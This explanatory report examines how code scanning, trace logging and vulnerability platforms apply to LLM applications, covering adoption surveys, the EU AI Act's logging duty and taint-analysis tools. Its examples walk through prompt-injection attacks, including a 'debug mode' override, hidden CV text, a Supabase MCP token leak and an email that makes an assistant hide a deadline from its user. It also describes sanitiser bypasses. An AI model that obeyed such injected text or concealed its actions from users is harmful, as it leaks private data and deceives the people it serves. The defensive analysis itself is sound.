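# Static code analysis, log monitoring and central vulnerability platforms for AI applications: adoption, findings and gaps

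## LLM applications and the three security controls

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces a likely continuation of the text it is given. An LLM application is a program that sends text to such a model and uses the output. Customer-service chatbots, coding assistants and document summarisers are examples. Most of their code is ordinary code for databases, user accounts and network connections, with the flaws such code tends to have. The model is unusual because nobody wrote its behaviour line by line and because strangers can influence it by writing to it in plain English.

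Companies can apply their existing software security controls to LLM applications. Static analysis examines a program's code for flaws without running it. Log monitoring checks the records that a program writes while it runs. Organisations use a vulnerability platform to collect, rank and track the flaws in their software. These controls predate language models and were designed for programs that do only what their code specifies, which is not true of a model.

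### The path of one request

Take an invented example. An online shop runs a support assistant that answers customers' emails. A customer asks where order 4417 is, and the answer sits in the shop's database, which understands queries in the language SQL. The model writes the query. With everything inessential removed, the program is seven lines long:

```
1  email  = inbox.next()
2  pages  = search_help_pages(email.body)
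3  prompt = INSTRUCTIONS + pages + email.body
4  query  = model.complete(prompt)
5  rows   = db.execute(query)
6  reply  = model.complete(REPLY_INSTRUCTIONS + email.body + str(rows))
7  send(email.sender, reply)
```

Line 2 finds help pages that resemble the email, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Line 3 joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the help pages and the email into one text, the prompt. On line 4, the model outputs a query such as `SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = 4417`. Line 5 runs the query, line 6 has the model turn the result into a polite reply, and line 7 sends it.

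The database query is a tool, a function the model can call. In this example, the program always runs the same tool. If the developer had added tools for refunds and cancellations and let the model choose among them, the assistant would be an agent. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which an MCP server offers tools to any agent that connects.

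*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path of a request through such a system into eight stages, from the user's first message to the final reply. The middle stages, in which the model consults documents, plans and calls tools, can repeat many times. Outside text can enter along the way as well as at the start. In the support assistant, it enters through the email, any help page that an outsider can edit, and the database rows on line 5 if one contains a delivery note that a customer typed.

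### Prompt injection

Suppose the email asks about order 4417 and then adds a paragraph telling the assistant that the support team needs the names and addresses of 200 customers. The model may well write a query for them. Line 5 runs the query because it is valid and the program has permission to read the table, and line 7 sends the list to the attacker.

This is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the application. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, someone tells a financial assistant that it is now in debug mode and should print the last ten credit card numbers. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page or email that the model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, describes a CV whose hidden text tells a recruiter's screening system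 to approve the candidate. The support assistant is a borderline case because the email is both the customer's request and a document that the shop processes, but it usually counts as indirect.

A published attack closely resembles the invented one. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes an attack that the security firm General Analysis devised against a coding agent with access to a Supabase database. A developer asks the agent to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains instructions to read a private table of access tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message, where the attacker can read them. The agent's database account bypasses the rules that normally limit who sees which rows. Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* that no customer had reported such a leak and that the risk comes from how LLMs interact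 with tools in general. Willison noted that read-only access would have kept the tokens from getting out. Read-only access would not protect the support assistant, which never writes to the database and leaks data through its replies.

Databases had a similar problem for decades. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a web form, and a careless program pastes it into a query. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that LLMs allow a similar fix. A model receives one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts the next token, and nothing in that process separates commands from data.

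Developers label the parts of a prompt as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and they train models to give these labels different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models follow these labels. They wrapped the same web text in different labels and trained a classifier to recognise, from the model's internal activity, which label a piece of text carried. Because the text never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then took a conversation that included the model's own reasoning and labelled all of it as a user's message. The classifier still gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning and 2% of being the user's, which showed that the style of the text had overridden its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose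 from 2% where this confusion between roles was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

The success rate of prompt injection depends heavily on the model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so a stranger attacking by email would probably succeed less often.

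Some newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers given 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. For comparison, a 0.5% chance per try would come to about 7% over 15 tries if they were independent. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, from around the start of December 2026, cites a tracker by the testing firm Gray Swan that puts the chance of compromise over 15 attacks at 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even 2.3% is a reason for a shop that answers every email it gets to limit what a successful injection can reach.

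One way to judge that reach is to check for Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of sending data out. The support assistant has all three. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) explains Meta's rule based on this idea, which allows an agent at most two of the three properties without a human's approval.

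### Following data through code

For injection flaws the important form of static analysis is taint analysis, which follows untrusted data from where it enters a program (the source) to where it can do harm (the sink). Imagine that the shop's programmer had used no model at all and had looked up orders by pasting the sender's name into a query:

```
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = '" + email.sender_name + "'")
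```

The scanner's list of sources includes the fields of an incoming email, so it marks the sender's name as tainted. Any value computed from a tainted one, through assignments or function calls, also becomes tainted, including the whole query string. Because the string reaches `db.execute`, which is on the list of sinks, the scanner reports the path. If the program had passed the name as a parameter, the scanner would have recognised a sanitiser (code between source and sink that checks data or makes it harmless) and reported nothing.

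Schneider writes in *Building a Security Scanner for LLM Apps* that general scanners often flag any unsanitised string at a sink without tracing where it came from, since good practice is to sanitise everything. Schneider, who builds a scanner for LLM applications at the security company Promptfoo, argues that this shortcut fails for such applications because passing a model's output to a database or a shell is often the purpose of the product. Flagging every case would overwhelm developers with alerts.

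In the support assistant the path runs from line 1 through the prompt and the model to line 5, and line 5 is the one to flag, provided that the scanner treats the model's answer as untrusted. Repairing it takes more than a sanitiser. The whole query comes from the model, which leaves no trusted frame into which to slot the untrusted part. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, guidance from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, recommends parameterised queries for every database operation that involves model output. That advice works if the program keeps the query for itself and takes only a value from the model:

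```
4  order = int(model.complete(prompt))
5  rows  = db.execute("SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = %s AND email = %s",
                      (order, email.sender))
```

It now hardly matters what the email gets the model to write, because `int()` either returns a whole number or stops with an error, and the database returns only an order that belongs to the address the reply will go to. But the assistant can answer only one kind of question. A shop that wants it to answer any question has to rely on a database account with narrow permissions, which are usually set outside the code that the scanner examines.

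### Logs, traces and the SIEM

A log is a running list of records showing, for example, who connected, which query ran and what failed. Large organisations send the logs of many systems to a SIEM (security information and event management system), which gathers them in one place and raises alerts when they match a rule. A classic rule triggers an alert when fifty failed logins to one account are followed by a success. Each record would mean little alone, and the pattern may span several machines.

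For an LLM application the useful unit is the trace, the linked records of one run, step by step. The attack on the support assistant might leave this one:

```
trace 7f3a  09:14:02  email_in    sender=20817
trace 7f3a  09:14:03  model_call  output="SELECT name, address FROM customers LIMIT 200"
trace 7f3a  09:14:03  db_query    table=customers  rows=200
trace 7f3a  09:14:06  email_out   recipient=20817
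```

None of these records is an error. The query was valid, the account had permission, and the email was sent successfully. The third record reveals the attack to anyone who knows that the assistant normally reads one row from the orders table. A rule on table names and row counts would have caught the attack, and could have stopped the reply if the rule had run before line 7.

The agent's reply to the user is a poor place to look for signs of an attack. Dziemian and colleagues counted most attacks as successful only if the agent's final answer concealed them. In one of their scenarios, an injected marketing email makes an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The summary looks normal to the user, and only the record of the tool call shows the harm. Dziemian and colleagues add that such records are often too long for a person to check.

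Experts therefore recommend extensive logging. David C suggests recording enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and every tool call. He also suggests watching failed calls closely, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right. Zhang and colleagues would also record which documents the model retrieved, a fingerprint of each passage to reveal tampering, and whether a tool that should return data has returned something that reads like an instruction. The drawback is that these logs accumulate customers' letters.

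### One record for each flaw

A company of any size has several scanners, outside testers, and customers who report problems, and they often find the same flaw. A vulnerability platform takes in all the reports, merges duplicates, ranks what remains by how much damage an attacker could do and how easily, and assigns each flaw to a team with a deadline. For the support assistant it might hold this:

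| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Flaw | Program runs model-written SQL unchecked |
| Location | Support assistant, line 5 |
| Type | CWE-89, SQL injection |
| Reports | Code scanner, 3 March; log alert on trace 7f3a, 9 March |
| Who can exploit it | Anyone with an email account |
| Severity | Critical |
| Owner, deadline | Customer-service software team, 16 March |
| Status | Open |

The platform's contribution is merging the reports. On 9 March, the merged reports showed that somebody had exploited the flaw in line 5, which had been one of many scanner warnings on 3 March.

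The flaw type comes from CWE, the public list of types of flaw. Its sister list, CVE, numbers individual flaws, and the US database NVD adds detail to those. Choosing the type is not straightforward. MITRE's *CWE-1426*, which covers improper validation of generative AI output, also fits, but MITRE advises analysts to check first whether a better-known weakness is the root cause. Prompt injection itself would be awkward to record as a vulnerability because it has no line of code to fix and no patch to wait for. The team can instead track and close the path that makes it dangerous.

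### Recall and precision

Recall and precision describe how well any detector works. Recall is the share of real flaws that it finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. If the shop's software contains 20 flaws and a scanner makes 30 reports, of which 12 are correct, the scanner's recall is 12/20, or 60%, and its precision is 12/30, or 40%. A person can measure precision by checking the reports, but measuring recall requires knowing all the flaws in advance, which is possible only with a test collection of known cases.

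When attacks are rare, a monitor with a low published false-alarm rate can still be unusable because most of its alerts are false. Suppose the assistant receives 100,000 emails a month, ten of them attacks, and a log detector catches nine of the ten but raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless emails. Its recall is 90%. But 1% of 99,990 is about 1,000 false alarms, so its precision is 9 in roughly 1,009, or under 1%, and staff would open more than a hundred alerts for each real attack.

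### The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

The usual list of risks is the Top 10 for LLM Applications. OWASP (2026) published its third version in August. Earlier versions relied on experts' judgement. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that for this version OWASP gave three-quarters of the weight to a vote of practitioners and a quarter to 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. A separate OWASP list, first published in December 2025, covers agents.

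Practitioners rank prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP explains that teams defend heavily against it, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. The way incidents are classified may explain as much of the gap. The support assistant's flaw, for example, would be recorded as SQL injection, although an injected email triggered it. A different OWASP report, summarised by Help Net Security, links prompt injection to six of the ten risk categories for agents.

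The ten entries follow in OWASP's order, with what each control could contribute in principle.

| Entry | Static analysis | Log monitoring | Vulnerability platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Paths from outside text to a sink | Suspicious prompts, unusual tool calls | The dangerous path, as a flaw to close |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Private data that code puts into prompts | Private data in replies | Testers' findings |
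| 3. Excessive agency (more tools, permissions or autonomy than the job needs) | Tools that the code offers the model | Calls outside the normal pattern | Inventory of agents and permissions |
| 4. Supply chain (tampered packages, models or data) | Little | Odd connections after an update | Inventory of components and their known flaws |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | Little | Sudden changes in documents or answers | Origin of models and data |
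| 6. Unbounded consumption (runaway use and cost) | Missing limits | Tokens and cost per user | Missing quotas |
| 7. Misinformation | Nothing | Little | Little |
| 8. Hidden context exposure (users extract instructions or tool descriptions) | Passwords in prompts | Replies that repeat the instructions | Testers' findings |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the document store behind RAG) | Searches that ignore who is asking | Documents that surface in unrelated searches | Badly configured stores |
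| 10. Improper output handling | Paths from model output to a sink | Failed or odd queries | The flagged line |

Schneider sees much the same limits to code scanning, leaving supply chains, model poisoning and misinformation to other methods. Schneider also considers consumption hard to judge from code, since only the developer knows how much use is acceptable. A supply-chain attack in March 2026 shows why an inventory matters. A backdoored version of LiteLLM, a package many agent frameworks use to reach their models, was on the public Python index for three hours, and Help Net Security counts nearly 47,000 downloads in that time. Scanning the shop's own seven lines would not have revealed the backdoor, but a list of which programs use LiteLLM, and in which version, would have shown staff which ones were affected.

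Improper output handling, the entry best suited to a code scanner, fell from fifth place to tenth in the 2026 edition. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh, and Invicti notes that it would have ranked near the top on the incident record alone. All three controls could miss an assistant telling a customer that her parcel has arrived while it is still in the warehouse, because line 5 may be safe, the trace looks like any other, and there is no flaw to file in the vulnerability platform.

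## How widely the three controls are used: surveys and legal duties

A survey with 1,340 responses suggests that most teams that build agents record what those agents do. The surveys of 2023 to 2026 provide only rough proxies for the use of static analysis and vulnerability platforms, because the companies that ran them mostly asked about AI security as a whole. None of the surveys asked about all three controls. The main legal pressure also concerns logs, but the EU eased it in July 2026 by postponing the logging duty for high-risk AI systems.

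### Gartner's poll of 2023

The earliest figures come from the research and advisory firm Gartner (2023), which polled 150 IT and information security leaders from 1 to 7 April 2023, about four months after the release of ChatGPT. All worked at organisations that were using, planning to use or exploring generative AI. Of these leaders, 34% said they were already using or implementing AI application security tools, 24% said the same of model monitoring, and 56% said they were exploring such products.

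Both lower figures combine organisations that had finished with those that had only begun, and a respondent who was still exploring generative AI may have had nothing to protect. "AI application security tools" could mean a filter on prompts, a code scanner or a product that stops staff pasting secrets into a chatbot. Model monitoring often means checking whether a model's accuracy drifts, rather than detecting attackers. Only 24% of respondents said they were responsible for generative AI security, so most were answering about work that someone else was in charge of. Even in a random sample of 150 people, the 34% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and Gartner drew its respondents from its own online community.

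### Scanning code before release

Vendor surveys in 2025 asked about LLM applications specifically, but not about individual controls. Pynt, which sells security testing for APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another), commissioned a survey of 250 people in September 2025. According to Pynt's *The AI security gap*, the respondents were security managers, engineering leaders and engineers in North America and four European countries, and they did not know that Pynt had commissioned the survey. Of the respondents, 54% said that LLM security was "fully deployed", and 24% were still introducing security for MCP, although 47% already had MCP in applications that customers use. Pynt's summary does not define "LLM security", so a company that filters the prompts of one chatbot and a company that scans, logs and tests everything it builds could both have chosen "fully deployed".

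StackHawk, which sells tools that test running applications, printed its question. In December 2025 it asked more than 250 application security staff, through an outside survey provider, "What is your current security strategy around LLM/AI applications?" O'Neal (2026), in *The 2026 State of AI-Era AppSec*, reports four answers:

- 41% use dedicated LLM security testing tools.
- 27% have a dedicated AI security programme.
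- 14% take a red-team approach, in which people attack the system to find its weaknesses.
- 18% have no specific strategy.

The answers add up to 100%, so each respondent apparently picked only one. If so, a company whose security programme includes testing tools would count only under the programme, and the 41% figure for testing tools would understate how many companies use them. That figure also combines code scanners with tools that send hostile prompts to a running application.

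StackHawk asked separately which testing tools respondents use on software of any kind, and 94% use at least one. The most common were software composition analysis, which checks a program's packages for known flaws (56%), API protection (51%) and dynamic testing, which probes a running program (48%). Static analysis is not in O'Neal's top three, so if StackHawk offered it as an answer, at most 48% chose it.

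A company that scans all its code also scans its LLM applications, and in that weak sense it has adopted static analysis. But the scan will find the flaw on line 5 of the support assistant only if the scanner treats the model's answer as untrusted. None of these surveys covered that, and even a good figure for the use of static analysis would not show it.

Security teams may also hear of an AI project too late to choose the right rules. Harness, which sells software delivery and security tools, surveyed 500 security practitioners in the US, the UK, France and Germany. LeadDev's *Shadow AI is leaving software teams dangerously exposed* (2025) reports that, according to the survey, 34% of developers notify the security team before starting an AI project and 53% before going live. Another 14% do so only after release or once something has gone wrong. TechNadu's *AI-Native App Boom Creates Security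 Blind Spots and Major Security Risks* adds that developers at 43% of the organisations consistently build security into AI applications from the start. These figures come from security staff, and developers might give a different account.

### Logs and traces

LangChain makes a framework for building agents and sells a tracing product, LangSmith. It ran a public survey from 18 November to 2 December 2025 and received the 1,340 responses mentioned above. Its report, *State of Agent Engineering*, separates any form of observability (the ability to see what a running system is doing) from detailed tracing, which lets a team inspect each agent step and tool call. Of all respondents, 89% had some observability and 62% had detailed tracing. Among the 57% with agents in production, the shares were 94% and 71.5%.

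A company would need detailed tracing to detect the attack on the support assistant, which was visible only in the record of the database query. Based on LangChain's percentages, about 770 respondents had agents in production, and about 220 of them lacked the tracing to look up a step like that query.

The 71.5% is an upper bound for security monitoring. LangChain argues that teams need tracing to debug failures, improve performance and build trust. Its report has no figures on how many companies search their traces for attacks or send them to a SIEM, or on how long they keep them. The sample also favours tracing, since 63% of the respondents work in technology and people who answer a tracing vendor's survey probably trace more than most.

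LeadDev's account of the Harness survey suggests the opposite, as more than half of the security leaders had no continuous insight into LLM prompts, training data or the API traffic between AI components and core systems. Both results could be true of the same company if its developers have traces that the security team never sees. Academic work does not resolve the difference. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on 306 survey responses and 20 interviews with development teams, but its four research questions cover uses, models, evaluation and the challenges of building agents.

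### Vulnerability platforms and inventories

No survey cited here gives the share of companies whose vulnerability platform covers their LLM applications. The nearest evidence is on whether companies know where they use LLMs, since a platform can track flaws only in applications the company knows it has. In the Harness survey, as TechNadu reports it, 62% had no way to tell where LLMs were in use across their organisation. The problem is milder for ordinary software. O'Neal reports that 30% of StackHawk's respondents were very confident that they could see at least 90% of what an attacker could reach in their applications, and that 37% rely on spreadsheets and quarterly surveys to find APIs and components. Half said their teams spend 40% or more of their time sorting and ranking findings, work that a vulnerability platform should reduce. The penetration-testing firm Cobalt publishes figures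 on how many flaws in LLM applications its clients fix, but these don't measure platform use.

The services that security companies sell are indirect evidence of which controls their customers use. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a survey of 50 AI security providers, which ran from November 2025 to January 2026. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) found that penetration testing, in which hired testers attack a system, dominates their services. Vulnerability management is widely offered for ordinary software but less consistently for AI.

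The table sets the three controls side by side, with a question that would produce a usable figure for each.

| Control | Closest figure | Usable? | Question that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 41% use dedicated LLM testing tools (O'Neal) | No, because it includes tests of running applications | Do your scanner's rules treat model output as untrusted? |
| Log monitoring | 71.5% of those with agents in production have detailed tracing (LangChain) | Yes for keeping logs, no for watching them | Do agent traces trigger security alerts, and who receives them? |
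| Vulnerability platform | 62% cannot tell where LLMs are in use (TechNadu, on the Harness survey) | No, because it measures a missing inventory | What share of your LLM applications does the platform list? |

### Official statistics

Official UK figures come from a better sample but a vaguer question. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) uses a representative sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities, surveyed by the research company Ipsos between August and December 2025. That year's survey added a section on AI. Among businesses, 21% had adopted some AI tools, and 31% were using, adopting or actively considering them.

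Ipsos put the question on security only to that 31%. It asked whether the organisation had "specific cyber security practices or processes in place to manage the risks" of using AI, according to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*. Of the businesses asked, 24% said yes, 31% said no and had no plans for the next 12 months, and 38% answered "No – but we may implement these in the next 12 months". DSIT's main report describes that 38% as planning to act, although they said only that they might.

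The 24% comes to about 7% of all UK businesses. The practices could include a rule against pasting customer data into ChatGPT, and "AI" covered both off-the-shelf tools and software that companies develop themselves. One small firm told the interviewers that its only AI was a "very restricted" chatbot on its website. It got the same question as a firm whose staff draft letters in ChatGPT, although only the website chatbot is exposed to strangers.

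DSIT also reports that 48% of businesses, and 91% of large ones, use security monitoring tools or monitor user activity in some way. These figures are a baseline for monitoring in general, and a company that monitors none of its systems is unlikely to start with its AI applications.

DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) is an earlier official survey based on telephone interviews with 350 businesses in January and February 2024. Of the 239 then using AI, 47% had no security practices specific to it and 13% were unsure, which leaves about 40% with some. The difference between this figure and the 24% in the later survey probably reflects the samples. The 2024 figure covers only current AI users, in sectors that DSIT chose partly for their likely uptake of AI, and the sample over-represented medium and large firms. DSIT did not weight the answers and warns that they do not represent British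 business as a whole. In that sample, 55% had invested in security monitoring tools, while 32% of businesses in the later survey used such tools.

### Comparing the surveys with one another

The surveys also disagree on simpler facts, such as how many organisations use AI. Lakera, which sells protection for LLM applications, collected 183 valid responses between June and August 2025. It recruited through its professional network, industry mailing lists and invitations to players of Gandalf, its online game about tricking a language model. In its *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025), 14% of organisations had agents in production. LangChain's figure a few months later was 57%. The gap is wider for AI in general, from DSIT's 21% of businesses that have adopted some AI tools to Pynt's 98% that have adopted LLMs or are doing so. Any percentage for a security control has the same problem,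 because it describes the companies that a particular vendor managed to reach.

Reported incident rates differ just as much. In Lakera's survey, 15% of respondents reported a security incident related to generative AI in the past year, while 76% in the Harness survey reported prompt injection incidents. Some respondents may have counted failed attempts, and the press accounts of the Harness survey do not limit the incidents to one year. If the Harness percentages refer to all 500 respondents, at least 38% reported prompt injection and also had no way to tell where LLMs were in use. These respondents could have noticed attacks in applications they knew about, but they cannot say how many attacks they missed.

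Pynt's summary reports that 49% of non-adopters avoid LLMs because of security, but it also puts non-adopters at 2% to 4% of organisations. That is five to ten people out of 250, and no share of a group that small rounds to 49%, so the figure must describe some other group.

The Pynt, Harness, Lakera and StackHawk surveys all came from vendors, and their conclusions tend to favour what the vendor sells. O'Neal recommends moving from static to runtime testing, which StackHawk sells. Lakera is the most open about its survey's limits, calling it a directional snapshot whose respondents may lean towards early adopters and people who already care about security. Nobody checked the answers in any of these surveys against a scanner, a log or a platform.

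A Gartner forecast is another reason to doubt that "fully deployed" means much. According to iTnews' *State of Security 2026* (2026), a sponsored supplement, Gartner expects that by 2028 at least half of organisations with public-facing AI applications will use AI application security products to protect them. Pynt's figure was already 54% in September 2025, which suggests that the two figures measure different things.

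### Securing AI applications and using AI to secure software

Some high figures concern the use of AI to secure software, rather than the use of the three controls on AI applications. Kholoosi, Le and Babar (2025), in *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 60 software security practitioners from 27 countries between March and May 2025. They recruited through Freelancer.com, checked each candidate's experience, and discarded seven of 67 completed questionnaires, some of which looked machine-written. Of the 60 practitioners, 51 (85%) had used AI tools to find, assess, repair or disclose software flaws. ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot were the most common tools, and 80% of those users treated the output as a recommendation that a person had to review.

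The 85% are people who use AI to examine code, which may not belong to an AI application. An LLM application might also go unexamined even if its developers use Copilot every day. On a nine-point frequency scale, the median answer was 7 for application security testing tools, 6 for manual review and 4 for AI tools. Established scanners are therefore routine among these specialists, although the category also includes dynamic testing and more than half of the sample works in cybersecurity services.

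The iTnews supplement uses "AI application security" in two senses. It values the "AI application security market" at $4.47 billion in 2024 and includes AI-enhanced code scanners for software of any kind in that market. A few lines later, in the Gartner forecast, the phrase means protecting AI applications.

### The EU's logging duty

The EU's AI Act imposes the main legal duty to log. Article 12 requires that a high-risk AI system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help identify when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article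 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer.

The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. The online shop's support assistant falls outside these categories, so Article 12 would not require the shop to log anything. A system that screens job applicants, like the one David C targeted with hidden text in his CV, counts as high-risk.

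A log that satisfies the Act might still not reveal that attack. The Act lists the events to record only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. A recruiter's system might log each applicant's number, score and time of processing. To find the hidden sentence, an investigator would also need the text that the model read. If the attack were discovered after seven months, the company might already have lawfully deleted the records.

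These duties were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. It moves most of the high-risk obligations for these systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI embedded in products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026). The delay is 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for products, according to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late, and that member states were late in setting up supervisory bodies.

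Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, AI in machines moves out of the full high-risk regime and under the EU's machinery rules. The European Commission must write the high-risk requirements, including Article 19 on keeping logs, into those rules, so the duty to keep logs will remain but in a different law.

The AI Act does much less to promote the other two controls, static code analysis and vulnerability platforms. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attacks on their specific weaknesses, including inputs crafted to make a model err, which arguably covers prompt injection. It does not prescribe code scanning, so a provider could meet the requirement with taint analysis or other tests. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does more to encourage vulnerability platforms, because it obliges makers of digital products to handle and report flaws.

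The UK relies on a voluntary code, the AI Security Code of Practice, and a standard that builds on it, ETSI EN 304 223. Among the 50 providers that DSIT surveyed, 92% knew the code and half referred to it when creating or selling services. Over half said regulatory requirements bring clients to them, and a larger majority said clients come for protection against breaches and disruption. Legislation would lead 51% to expand their services, and more client demand would lead 70% to do so, according to their responses. Around half said some clients show little interest because they believe their existing security is enough.

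## Tests of static analysis that follows a model's output through code

A company's existing code scanner will probably miss the flaw on line 5 of the support assistant. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that CodeQL and Semgrep, two established scanners, treat a model's output as opaque and never mark it as a source of untrusted data. They lose track of the taint from the email on line 1 at the model call on line 4, so neither detects untrusted data reaching the database.

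Researchers have adapted taint analysis by adding the model's output to the list of sources. As in ordinary software, the sinks are functions that run code or shell commands, query databases, open files or fetch web addresses. One such tool, TaintP2X, found 27 of 35 known flaws, and about a third of its reports on public code were false alarms.

### LLMSmith and call chains

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) presents LLMSmith, an early tool of this kind, built to find remote code execution (RCE), in which an outsider runs code of their choosing on a server. LLMSmith examines frameworks, the libraries on which developers build LLM applications, for chains of function calls that lead from a function offered to developers to one that executes code. LangChain had such a chain. A developer could create an agent that answers questions about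 a data table, and the framework would run Python written by the model to answer them.

LLMSmith took 20 seconds to extract 51 call chains from 11 frameworks, with a false-alarm rate of 13.7%. The team confirmed 20 flaws, 13 of which received CVE numbers. The team then attacked 51 applications that seemed to use the vulnerable functions and succeeded against 17, 16 by running its own code and one by SQL injection.

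A call chain is weaker evidence than a taint path because it shows that one function can call another, directly or indirectly, but not whether the model's output passes between them.

### How TaintP2X works

TaintP2X follows the answer itself. He, Wang and colleagues, in *TaintP2X*, presented it at a software engineering conference in April 2026. It extends Pysa, an open-source taint analyser for Python. Suppose the shop had divided the middle of its support assistant into small functions (simplified):

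```
def ask_model(prompt):
    return litellm.completion(MODEL, prompt)

def make_query(email):
    return ask_model(INSTRUCTIONS + search_help_pages(email.body) + email.body)

def run_query(sql):
    return db.execute(sql)

def handle(email):
    return run_query(make_query(email))
```

TaintP2X starts from a fixed list of 97 sources. 49 are functions from model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and 48 come from libraries such as LangChain and LiteLLM, which pass requests on to those providers. Two of the researchers each compiled a list, then merged them. The merged list includes the call to `litellm.completion`.

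The shop's other functions call LiteLLM only through `ask_model`, the shop's own wrapper. Real programs often have much more complicated wrappers, in which a taint analyser can lose track of the model's output. TaintP2X therefore finds each use of a listed source, extracts the surrounding function or class, and asks a language model (DeepSeek-V3) whether that code returns a model's answer. If it does, TaintP2X treats the wrapper as a source too. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) describes a similar method for ordinary software, in which a model proposes project-specific sources and sinks and the analyser checks them.

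Next, TaintP2X traces the program in both directions. Going forward from the sources, it marks `make_query` because it returns what `ask_model` returned, and then `handle` because it calls `make_query`. Going backward from a list of 236 sinks, it marks `run_query` because its argument ends up in `db.execute`, and then `handle` because it supplies that argument. Only `handle` has both marks. TaintP2X then checks that the value returned by `make_query` is the one passed to `run_query`. If it is, the path is complete.

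The language model then reviews each path to remove false alarms. It checks whether an outsider can influence the prompt, and dismisses the path if the developer wrote the whole prompt in advance. It also checks whether any function along the path makes the answer harmless. In the shop's program, the prompt contains the customer's email and nothing checks the query, so the model should keep the path. If the shop had made the repair with `int()`, the model should dismiss the path because a whole number can do no damage.

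It can be hard to tell whether a sanitiser works. TaintP2X found a flaw in AnyNode, a component for the visual workflow tool ComfyUI that runs Python written by a model. AnyNode first checks the code against a list of forbidden names such as `eval`, `exec` and `open`, but the researchers got the model to write a file using a Python function that was not on the list. In another case, the coding tool gpt-engineer put `/tmp/repo/` in front of every file path to keep the model inside that folder, but a path containing `../../` still led outside it. A scanner that accepted any check as a sanitiser would have marked both programs as safe.

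### The test on known flaws

He and colleagues compared TaintP2X with two rivals, LLMSmith and AgentFuzz, on 35 known flaws. They took 17 of the flaws from published work on the two rivals and 18 from the bug-bounty site huntr, the NVD and GitHub's security advisories. TaintP2X found 27 of the 35, a recall of 77%. LLMSmith found 17 and AgentFuzz found 7.

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentFuzz, which combines static analysis with fuzzing, which means sending running software many inputs until one causes trouble. AgentFuzz uses CodeQL to find the sinks and the functions that lead to them. A language model then writes plain-English requests likely to make the agent call those functions, and AgentFuzz revises the requests until a piece of harmless test code reaches the sink.

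Many of the other tools' misses are flaws that they could not analyse at all. LLMSmith does not cover SQL injection, file access or web requests, which account for 13 of the 35 flaws. AgentFuzz needs a running agent, but most of the flaws are in frameworks, so it could not analyse 23. The gap between the tools is smaller when those cases are left out.

| Rival | Flaws the rival could analyse | Found by the rival | Found by TaintP2X among the same flaws |
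|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | 22 | 17 | 18 |
| AgentFuzz | 12 | 7 | 10 |

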